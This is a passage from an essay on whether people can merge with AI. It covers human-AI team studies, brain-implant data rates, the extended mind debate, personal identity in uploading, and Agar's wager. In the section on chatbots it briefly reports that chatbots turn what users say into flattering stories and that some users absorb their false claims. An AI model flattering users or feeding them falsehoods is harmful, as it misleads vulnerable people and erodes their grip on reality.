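The experiments underrepresent cases that might favour teams. Only three assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as a sensible manager would, and the analysis had to leave out tasks that neither could do alone. But AI has improved greatly since June 2023 and now beats people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, people who share a decision with AI will now make the result worse more often than they did then.

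Research with newer models is consistent with this. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Communication did fail, since users often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. But a faster link would not have fixed the omissions, because users left the details out when they didn't know which ones mattered.

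The evidence is more encouraging for creative work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble on developing new products, and individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The study did not test AI working alone, so it shows that AI helps people but not that people improve on what AI can do by itself.

### Would a direct link be faster?

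Zheng and Meister expect an implant to make a healthy person almost no faster, and they call the belief that it would help "the Musk illusion". They argue that people could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second and so feel able to do them all at once, but in practice do only one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

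Much of this is accepted by Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, the brain-implant company that tested its device on sheep. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for human behaviour. He also calculates that if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The body could therefore send far more than people ever use it to send, which is hard to explain if the body is what limits the mind.

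Angle nevertheless defends implants with high data rates. He compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read a number plate even though the number itself takes only a few bytes to send. An implant may likewise have to record a lot of neural activity to recover a slow stream of intentions accurately, which is a good reason to build better electrodes.

He also argues that people want more from an implant than efficient output. Telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing, and a spoken description of a face is no substitute for seeing it. He is right, and this is a strong argument for restoring movement and sight, but it doesn't support Musk's argument, which is about keeping up with machines.

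Neuralink's results so far are consistent with the limit that Zheng and Meister describe. Its record of 11.32 bits per second falls within the 10 to 12 they give for the best performance in laboratory tests of movement. If they are right, more electrodes should raise the record only slowly. Musk suggested in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second within about five years, roughly 90,000 times the current record. A rise to 20 or 30 bits per second would prove little, because the methods of counting bits differ, but a rise to 1,000 on a test where people choose their own actions would be strong evidence against the limit.

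Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is more open to such a result. All existing measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary tools, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Nobody has measured how fast such a stream might be.

Even if the brain holds signals that would allow a faster link, reading them would not be enough, because the brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say and actions that they cancel. Jiang argues that a decoded thought becomes communication only when the person recognises it and confirms that they want to express it. Software can make confirming easier by predicting what the person is likely to want, so early improvements may be large. But a more sensitive device also picks up more half-formed thoughts, and the person can check them only so fast. In an early example of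 this problem, Kunz's decoder produced numbers while participants were counting shapes.

Keeping up with AI also means taking in what it produces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that implants would help with this. He noted that the retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second and that a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. More data would not make anyone think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain could process it. Healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant by looking at a screen, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

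In an interview with the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher observed that people can see and read text much faster than they can understand it. A feed into the visual cortex would deliver the words of a difficult contract sooner, but the reader would still have to work out what they meant.

Kurzweil hopes to avoid this step by putting knowledge directly into the mind. Bostrom objected that every brain represents concepts in its own way, so brains lack the shared format that lets computers exchange files. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises him as saying that downloading from one brain to another therefore seems infeasible. A device might eventually learn how one person's brain represents concepts, but as the previous section explained, nobody yet knows how to write even a single fact into a brain.

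### Could a link speed up thinking itself?

Supporters of merging can reply that this argument assumes an ordinary brain, so the five hours of thinking in the calculation never change. If an implant made communication instant and doubled the speed of thought, the task would take 3.4 hours and run 29 times faster. Further improvements in thinking would remove the limit of 20 altogether.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but little is known about how to build such an implant. One approach would be to let people follow many trains of thought at once. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though examining a hundred at once would give them a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't do this, and engineers can hardly remove a limit without knowing its cause. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested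 that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

Jiang suggests that the pace of thought might be hard to change because the brain has to match the speed of the muscles. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet many of their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, possibly because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals. If so, the brain's timing is part of how it controls the body, and speeding up one without the other could cause trouble. This is a guess based on evolution, and no experiment has tested it in people.

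The closest direct evidence is the memory implant described earlier, but it helped patients remember images and didn't show that they could reason faster.

Experiments on monkeys suggest that the brain can learn to use a link in new ways, but only at its own slow pace. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor using electrodes in the motor cortex, then changed how patterns of neural activity moved it. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule relied on combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but mostly failed if it required different ones. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could learn some of the harder patterns with several days of practice.

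Jiang expects brain stimulation to speed up some kinds of learning, but not to install a skill. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of the hands and on years of correcting mistakes by ear. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex into someone else's would not fit the second person's hands. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which depend less on the body, would be easier to transfer.

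The remaining possibility is to let the computer do the thinking. Bostrom argued that making sense of information involves almost the whole brain, so upgrading the brain enough would mean building a replacement for nearly all of it. That replacement would amount to a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside a skull. Supporters of merging have to explain why the result would still be the person thinking faster, rather than a slow person attached to a fast machine.

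## Can a machine be part of a person's mind?

A supporter of merging could answer that a slow person attached to a fast machine may be a single mind. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the best-known argument for this view in *The extended mind*. They held that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's life. If they are right, people were merging with their tools long before computers existed, and nobody needs surgery to do it.

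Clark and Chalmers started their argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They took it as clear that the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, and argued that the button does the same job outside the head. Under their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

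Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people hold many beliefs that they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written down 51st Street, he would have gone there instead.

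Otto takes longer than Inga to find the address. To show that this doesn't matter, Clark and Chalmers described Lucy, whose memory has a poor connection to the rest of her brain. She recalls the address less efficiently, but she still believes it. If so, a fast link isn't what makes something part of a mind, and the data rates Musk hopes for would not settle whether he had merged with a computer.

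Not everything a person can look up counts as a belief, or readers would believe every book in the library. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's notebook that make his case a clear one:

1. He always has it with him, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He believes what he reads there without checking it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

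They thought the first three were crucial but were less sure about the fourth, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

### Part of the mind, or a tool?

Adams and Aizawa opened their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by joking that Clark would say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because someone had coupled it to a mathematician. Their point is that two things can interact closely without one being part of the other. The nerves that make a muscle contract connect directly to it, but they aren't part of the muscle. Wheeler (2010), in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, is sympathetic to the thesis but agrees that an object doesn't become part of a person's thinking just because the thinking depends on it.

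This objection defeats any argument from coupling alone. But Clark and Chalmers argued from the job the notebook does, and Clark maintained in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the objection does not undermine their case. The two sides disagree about how similar the notebook's job must be to that of biological memory. Clark suggested that a single scientific account might cover both Otto's notebook and his biological memory, as systems that store, transform and retrieve information. Adams and Aizawa answered that DVD players also process information, and that nobody has found psychological laws that apply to both brains and tools.

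Adams and Aizawa also proposed a stricter test, that every mental process must involve some meaning that doesn't rest on convention. The words in a notebook mean something only because people agree on what words mean, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Clark objected that people can think with conventional symbols, for example by picturing overlapping circles to work out what two groups have in common. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Similarly, nobody could picture a car before someone had invented cars, but the meaning of the mental picture still doesn't depend on agreement.

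Some of their evidence is now out of date. To show that devices process information differently from brains, they pointed out that consumer electronics could not handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. AI can now do all three. It may do them differently from brains, but critics can no longer infer this from machines' inability to do them. In any case, Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept extended minds as a logical possibility and deny only that any exist.

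Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offered a simpler alternative, accepting that people rely on their surroundings in surprising ways but saying that they use them as tools. On this view, Otto believes that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers had called this kind of explanation needlessly complicated, because it mentions the notebook every time Otto acts, while nobody mentions Inga's memory each time she does. Rupert thought the complication was worth accepting, since it explains what Otto does without counting the notebook as part of his mind.

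Rupert's best argument concerns the phone book. Anyone with a phone could ring directory enquiries, get a number easily and believe it without checking. The first three conditions therefore seem to imply that Otto already knows every listed number, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this by requiring that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past, which he never did with those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the head, so the notebook's status then depends on an internal process, and it looks like a tool again. Rupert conceded that defenders of the extended mind can give consciousness this special role and still count the notebook as part of the mind, but they then have less reason to prefer their view to his.

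Rupert added that notes on paper work too differently from memory to count as the same kind of thing. Someone who kept track of a conversation by writing everything down and leafing back through the pages could hardly converse. A computer that supplied the right detail instantly would weaken this objection, so the case for an extended mind may be stronger for some machines than for notebooks.

### Phones, chatbots and implants

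A phone's contact list does well on all four conditions. Its owner carries it everywhere, finds a number in seconds, dials it without questioning it and usually chose to save it. Websites viewed on the same phone do much worse. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Some of the information a phone provides may therefore be part of its owner's mind while other information is not.

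A chatbot can meet the first two conditions for someone who turns to it all day, but the condition of trust is harder to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto accepts what is in his notebook without checking it, whereas people should not accept a language model's answers automatically. Someone who uses the model well therefore consults it as they would an adviser, rather than extending their mind into it. The experiments on human-AI teams support this advice, since the teams that did well were those whose members could tell when to overrule the AI.

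A user who trusts everything the chatbot produces would meet the third condition, but that trust can be harmful. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the proposed link between chatbots and psychosis, contrasts chatbots with a static notebook. A chatbot keeps replying for as long as the user keeps writing and quickly turns what the user tells it into a flattering story, and some users build its false claims into their picture of reality.

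The fourth condition rules out most of what a chatbot produces, because the chatbot composes its answers on the spot and the user can't have accepted them beforehand. Asking for an answer isn't enough, because, as Rupert noted, a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke without grasping what is in it. But if a chatbot keeps notes that its user has read and approved, those notes could be as much a part of the user's mind as Otto's notebook is of his, even if the model that reads them is not.

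Companies also alter their models, sometimes without telling users. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. Unnoticed changes alone can't disqualify a chatbot from being part of a person's mind, because human memory also fades and distorts without the person noticing. The more important difference is that a company can deliberately change a chatbot to benefit the company.

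Yet none of the four conditions excludes a system whose aims come from someone else. Clark and Chalmers even allowed that, in a very close couple, one partner might hold some of the other's beliefs, and partners have aims of their own. So a company's control over a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot isn't part of the user's mind. But if it were, the company could change what its customers believe by updating the chatbot. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and such an update would be an example.

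Clark remains hopeful about the technology. In his 2025 article "Extending Minds with Generative AI", he argues that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that people will have to learn when to trust the new ones. Other writers think generative AI needs a category of its own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extender", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust. It warns that such systems can weaken the abilities they extend, make people dependent and manipulate them. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) place work with generative AI between creation that a person directs from within and extended processes that rely on things outside the body.

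Another difficulty is which part of the system controls the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) encountered this in *ChatGPT, extended*, when they asked whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a searchable database of 58 of his publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes the answer. Unlike Otto, who decides to open his notebook, the model never decides to consult the database. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy doesn't qualify as an extended system, and noted that one could just as well treat the model as part of the app.

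A similar doubt applies to people who hand long tasks to AI. Someone who types a 20-word request and receives a finished report hours later has started the process but controlled little of it. A manager who gives the same request to an employee can't claim to have done the employee's thinking, and using an AI seems no different. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who reasons that once AI is part of us, its achievements will be ours. The extended mind thesis lets him argue that some machines could be part of us, but it works best for machines that store what a person already believes and worst for machines that do the thinking.

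If location doesn't decide whether a device is part of a person's mind, an implant doesn't qualify just because it is inside the head. The four conditions also fit implants poorly, because they concern stored beliefs, and most current implants turn attempted movements into commands. For the man in Card's study, the cursor is more like a hand than a memory. He corrects some of what his speech decoder produces, so he doesn't trust it the way Otto trusts his notebook.

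The memory implant that Hampson and colleagues tested is a better candidate, because it took part in a process that everyone regards as mental. Adams and Aizawa could still reply that the device helps cause a memory without being part of the patient's mind.

### Does dependence amount to merging?

A more direct argument is that people who cannot function without a machine have already merged with it. The Conversation's *Futurists predict a point where humans and machines become one* comes close to this when it describes the Singularity as the start of a time when people are inseparable from machines and could not function as human beings without them. Clark and Chalmers gave the idea some support by noting that removing the external part of a coupled system makes a person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would.

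People can come to rely on AI for things they used to do unaided. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, the doctors became less likely to find precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study compared the periods before and after the change without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the decline.

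In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant scored lower on a later quiz taken without it. They had failed to gain a skill, whereas the doctors may have lost one, but either would leave people more dependent on the machine.

A defender of the extended mind could say that the doctors' skill now belongs to doctor and machine together. Rupert's view explains the results equally well. He granted that people who write things down may become worse at remembering them, but argued that this shows only that they have changed how they use their brains. A person can depend completely on a device without it becoming part of their mind, as a diver depends on an air tank to stay conscious.

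Smart and colleagues imagined a version of Inga who has a good memory but uses a notebook as Otto does. They argued that her ability to manage without the notebook makes no difference to whether it is part of her mind. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper may also be able to do it in their head. If Smart and colleagues are right, measuring how badly a person would cope without a machine doesn't show whether it is part of their mind.

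*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* suggests measuring instead whether what the person remembers changes the machine's records, and whether those records change what the person later recalls or infers. Information that the two maintain together should also carry over from one kind of task to another, such as from conversation to planning, and the person should be able to correct errors and stay in control. Someone who gets lost without a navigation app could fail most of these tests, because nothing they remember about the route changes the app's map and they remember little of the map.

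## Would someone who merged with a machine still be the same person?

Even if a machine can be part of a person's mind, the person might not survive if the machine took over all of it. If electronics gradually replaced a whole brain, the result might be the same person with new parts, a new person with the old one's memories, or an unconscious machine that behaved like the original. This risk comes mainly from replacing brain tissue and from uploading. Neuralink's implant leaves almost the whole brain in place, so hardly anyone doubts that its users remain the same people.

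Some patients with brain stimulators say they feel like a different person, but they usually mean that their character has changed. Philosophers who study personal identity ask the more basic question of whether the earlier person still exists. Having the same qualities isn't enough to make someone the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, an extract from his 2010 article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, and notes that if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead.

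### Four views of what a person is

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe four influential views, which have different consequences for anyone thinking of merging:

- On the psychological view, people persist through their memories, beliefs and character. A machine could in principle carry these on, so a person might survive without a brain.
- On the brain or body view, a person is a particular physical thing, and thought cannot move to another material. Replacing enough of the brain kills the person.
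- On the soul view, a person is something immaterial. Survival depends on whether the soul stays with the altered brain, and nobody knows how to check.
- On the no-self view, which Turner and Schneider associate with the Buddha and David Hume, there are experiences but no lasting self that has them. Survival is then no reason for or against merging.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. Another 12 per cent favoured the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and mind, as it would be if people had souls. In a follow-up survey in 2020, about 27 per cent leaned towards saying that a person whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would survive, and roughly twice as many said the person would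 die.

Kurzweil holds patternism, a version of the psychological view. In *The Singularity Is Near* he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. Susan Schneider, who quotes the passage in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), connects it to the theory that the mind is a program run by the brain. If that theory is right, it seems natural to think that a person survives wherever their program keeps running.

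Kurzweil's evidence is that the body constantly replaces its material. He writes that even neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. He exaggerates, because neurons in the cortex generally keep their DNA for life, but much of the brain's other material does turn over, and people survive the change. A person therefore can't be just a fixed collection of molecules. It doesn't follow that preserving the pattern alone is enough to preserve the person, since a brain that renews its molecules is still a living brain.

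Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location, whereas people are in particular places and make things happen. A patternist can answer that a person is a running program, which is a physical process. But two machines running the same program carry out two separate processes, so it's no longer obvious that someone could move from one machine to the other.

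Patternism also gives people a reason to avoid the most ambitious mergers. Kurzweil wants to make human intelligence millions of times greater, and a mind that changed so much might keep little of its original pattern. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before.

Smaller additions might strengthen identity. Turner and Schneider suggest that a device could help someone with Alzheimer's disease keep memories that link her to her past. They are less sure about people who rely on a camera that records their day and edits it into a story. Some philosophers think people maintain their identity by making sense of their own lives, and such a camera might do this for them.

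### Would the person still be conscious?

Moravec designed his imaginary brain operation to make the move from brain to computer seem safe. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the simulation, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference. The surgeon then connects the simulation permanently, removes the layer and starts on the next one. By the end, the skull is empty and, if all has gone well, the patient's mind is running on a computer.

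Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. If so, the patient's experiences would stop at some point while the computer went on talking as before. Chalmers disagrees and thinks consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. His argument for this is called the fading qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

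Suppose engineers replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour can't change, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from rich conscious experience to none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, yet still describe colours and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most probably remain, and that a fully electronic brain would have it too.

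The argument assumes that perfect replacement chips are possible, which they wouldn't be if neurons do something that no computer can reproduce. It also relies on a judgement about what is plausible. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. If the assistant were inside her brain and worked perfectly, her mind could shrink without her noticing. People can make mistakes of this kind. In Anton syndrome, patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But their brains no longer work normally, whereas everything in Chalmers' example still does.

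*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) treats gradual replacement as a common challenge to theories in which the mind is not purely physical. But Chalmers holds such a theory himself, and he uses gradual replacement to argue against the claim that consciousness needs living tissue. Both physicalists and non-physicalists can make that claim.

In Schneider's proposed chip test, surgeons would put a chip in place of tissue in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask the patient whether any experience had gone missing. If the patient reported a loss, that would be evidence against that kind of chip. A report of no loss would prove much less, because a chip that copied the tissue's output perfectly would lead to the same report whether or not the patient still felt anything.

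The same problem makes it useless to ask uploads whether they survived. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, express enthusiasm.

Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system, so copying the system's structure can't transfer it. He adds that an upload without consciousness would continue nothing worth having, and that a conscious upload's experiences would belong to "it" and not to "me". Chalmers argues separately about whether a conscious upload would be someone else, which is a different question from whether an upload could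 be conscious.

### Do small steps add up?

Imagine that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months. The circuits do exactly what the tissue did, and Dave stays conscious throughout. Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. After each operation, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
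3. Therefore the patient with a wholly electronic brain is Dave.

Anyone who thinks that one of the operations kills Dave has to say which one. Each operation can involve as little as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that he could probably survive if a Lego brick replaced 1 per cent of his brain, since people survive fairly common head injuries. He could not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego, so surviving one small change doesn't guarantee surviving the ninetieth. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would keep the brain working, but Weir says Chalmers can't rely on this difference without assuming what he set out to prove, that a working copy of the brain preserves the person. The objection exposes a real gap in the logic, but a critic should still be able to explain what goes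 wrong with Dave's brain, as is easy to do for the Lego one.

One answer is that Dave dies gradually. After one month he has survived almost completely, but he survives less and less as the months pass. Chalmers replies that, if so, the normal replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone. Defenders of the brain view can resist this, because the body replaces living tissue with living tissue, while Dave's surgeons replace it with silicon.

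Chalmers also cites Dave's unbroken stream of consciousness as very strong evidence that one person is there throughout. According to Weir, Joseph Corabi and Schneider objected that the early part of the stream could belong to Dave and the later part to a new artificial mind, with no gap between them. They were equally unimpressed by Chalmers' prediction that friends and relatives would come to accept gradual uploading as survival, because those people would also accept a replica if they couldn't tell the difference.

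Egan (1995) built the story "Learning to Be Me" around this worry. Everyone in it has a small computer, the jewel, in their head. Personal Anthology's *‘Learning to Be Me’ by Greg Egan* (2025) explains that the jewel learns to mimic the brain because it is reset whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, before the brain declines. The jewel then takes control of the body, and surgeons discard the brain. The narrator's parents reveal that they have already switched and ask whether they had seemed any different. He has to admit that they hadn't, but this is no comfort, because their jewels had trained for years to seem the same. Later, the mechanism that corrects the jewel in his own head fails, and he finds that he can't control his body and realises that he is the jewel.

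### What if there are two?

Egan's jewel is a copy of the brain, not a gradual replacement, and both exist at once until the switch. Schneider uses a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue against patternism. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour, so he pays a company to scan his brain and create an android with the same pattern. He expects to wake up as the android, but he climbs out of the scanner still with his tumour. He has to live out his days on the moon, while the android takes over his property and legal identity.

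According to patternism, both the original and the copy are Jake. But they are in different places and having different experiences, so they can't be one person. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern isn't enough to be Jake. Destroying the original brain during the scan doesn't seem to make the copy Jake either. As Chalmers puts the argument, if the copy isn't the original person while that person is alive, it's hard to see how killing him would make it so.

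Some philosophers think people survive as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, so the android would be Jake if the man in the scanner had died. The drawback is that Jake's survival would then depend on what happened to someone else. Others think a person can continue as both. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* develops this idea as "branching psychological identity". Chalmers considers this kind of answer the best one open to optimists, although it gives both Jakes a claim to the same house. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) points out that uploading raises no harder puzzles about identity than the older philosophical debate about moving a person into a new body.

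Schneider considers adding to patternism the requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who flew to the moon meets this requirement, but the android does not, because Jake's life would have to jump from the scanner to a different body. The requirement solves the problem of duplicates, but it means that nobody can survive uploading by scanning.

Gradual replacement doesn't obviously break the requirement, since the changing brain stays in the same skull. The case is less clear if the brain's functions move one by one to a distant data centre, because the person would have no single location during the move.

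Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that people who trust gradual replacement of the brain should also trust scanning it and building a copy. If surgeons replaced 1,000 neurons a second, the operation would take about 1,000 days. They could speed it up until they replaced the whole brain at once, and no particular speed seems to be the point at which the patient would start to die. Wiley and Koene argued that replacing the whole brain at once differs from building a copy elsewhere only in how far away the new brain is.

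Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that how fast parts are replaced matters even for ordinary objects. A car survives years of repairs, but if a mechanic threw out every part and built the same model from new ones in a day, the owner would have a new car. Weber thinks this is because an object persists only if its earlier state causes its later state, and parts that have just arrived can't provide that link.

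To show how the speed of change affects this link, Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part becomes established after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, 97 are established at any moment. That number falls to 85 if five change per unit, to 70 if ten do, and to zero if all 100 change at once. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) has a similar definition of continuity, under which all the material can change provided that each state of the system causes the next from within.

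Weber's reply shows that people can consistently accept gradual replacement and reject scanning, but it doesn't establish how slow the replacement must be. The three units are only an illustration, and nobody knows how long a chip would take to become an established part of a brain. If it became one as soon as it worked, replacing the brain in a few seconds might be as safe as taking several years. Weber also accepts that at some speeds there may be no definite answer to whether the patient survived. That is harder to believe about oneself than about a car, perhaps because nobody can imagine what it would be like to half survive.

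Turner and Schneider see no way to test theories of identity, so they advise anyone who suspects that the brain view is right not to let machines replace brain tissue. AI components could instead assist an intact brain, and biological treatments could keep it alive for longer. They also want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

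Their advice seems to permit Kurzweil's link to the cloud, as long as the brain stays whole, although they warn that some additions might be too radical for the person to survive. But on the brain view, the person would be only the small biological part of the new system, and would die when the brain did.

### Does it matter who survives?

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, thought that people care about identity too much. Weir explains his argument with uploads. Suppose that a person would survive having their mind moved to one computer, but technicians put it on two. The two uploads are different people, so they can't both be the original, and neither has the better claim. The original person has therefore ceased to exist, even though each upload is as good as the single one that would have counted as survival. Parfit asked, "how can a double success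 be a failure?" He concluded that what matters is having the right psychological connections to someone in the future, such as memories and intentions, rather than being the same person.

Weir argues that this conclusion undermines the usual case for merging. Transhumanists tell people that they personally could escape death, and Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is signed "Your Possible Future Self". They explain this by saying that a person is only a pattern. But if Parfit is right, people who believe they are only patterns have much less reason to care whether they survive. Someone who wants to live forever needs a deeper kind of identity, such as a soul, and nobody can show that a soul would transfer to a computer.

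The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejected Parfit's reasoning. He argued that someone who values cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start valuing those solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir replies with the example of a person who treasures amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness. This person could reasonably value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

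The amethyst example applies to people who care about the future only because they believe in something like a soul. It applies less well to people who want to finish a book or see their children grow up, since these hopes seem to depend more on memories and intentions than on any deeper identity. For them, a psychological successor may be good enough. But as Weir points out, people who value these psychological connections have reason to keep them strong, and so to prefer modest changes over becoming a superintelligence.

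### Is uploading worth the risk?

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar proposed a way to decide about uploading a mind without settling what computers can experience. He called it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, uploading replaces a person with an unconscious machine and amounts to suicide. If Ray Kurzweil is right that an uploaded mind would be conscious, the person gains a longer life and far greater intelligence. Someone who refuses to upload keeps a good biological life in either case, and Agar thinks the possible loss from uploading outweighs the possible gain.

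Agar originally wrote that any chance of Searle being right that computers cannot think was enough reason to refuse uploading. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that too many actions carry some risk of death for such a rule to guide anyone. The philosopher John Danaher recounts in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) that Agar conceded this and argued instead that the risk is large enough to matter. Agar thought that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think should refuse to upload.

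Danaher's earlier post, *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), expresses the wager in terms of expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of surviving as a conscious upload, U the value of life as an upload, and B the value of life without uploading. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when:

p × U > B

If uploading has an 80 per cent chance of working, it is worthwhile when life as an upload would be more than 25 per cent better than the alternative. The risk alone therefore doesn't settle whether to upload. Agar also has to show that life as an upload would not be that much better.

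One of his reasons is that he expects medicine to have made biological life much longer and healthier by the time uploading exists, so people who refuse it will already have most of what they want. He compares the extra benefit of uploading to a bigger lottery prize. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the larger prize isn't a hundred times as useful to them. He also fears that a vastly more intelligent being might stop caring about its own children. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that an upload's life would be thousands of times better, but a quarter is a much lower threshold.

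Agar left out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, and including it strengthens his case. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload is conscious and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that it is the same person. The probability of survival falls to 48 per cent, so life as an upload has to be more than twice as good for uploading to be worth the risk. The table uses invented values to show how the choice changes.

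| Situation | p | U | B | p × U | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, small benefit | 80% | 110 | 100 | 88 | Refuse |
| Healthy, large benefit | 80% | 200 | 100 | 160 | Upload |
| Healthy, large benefit, doubts about identity | 48% | 200 | 100 | 96 | Refuse |
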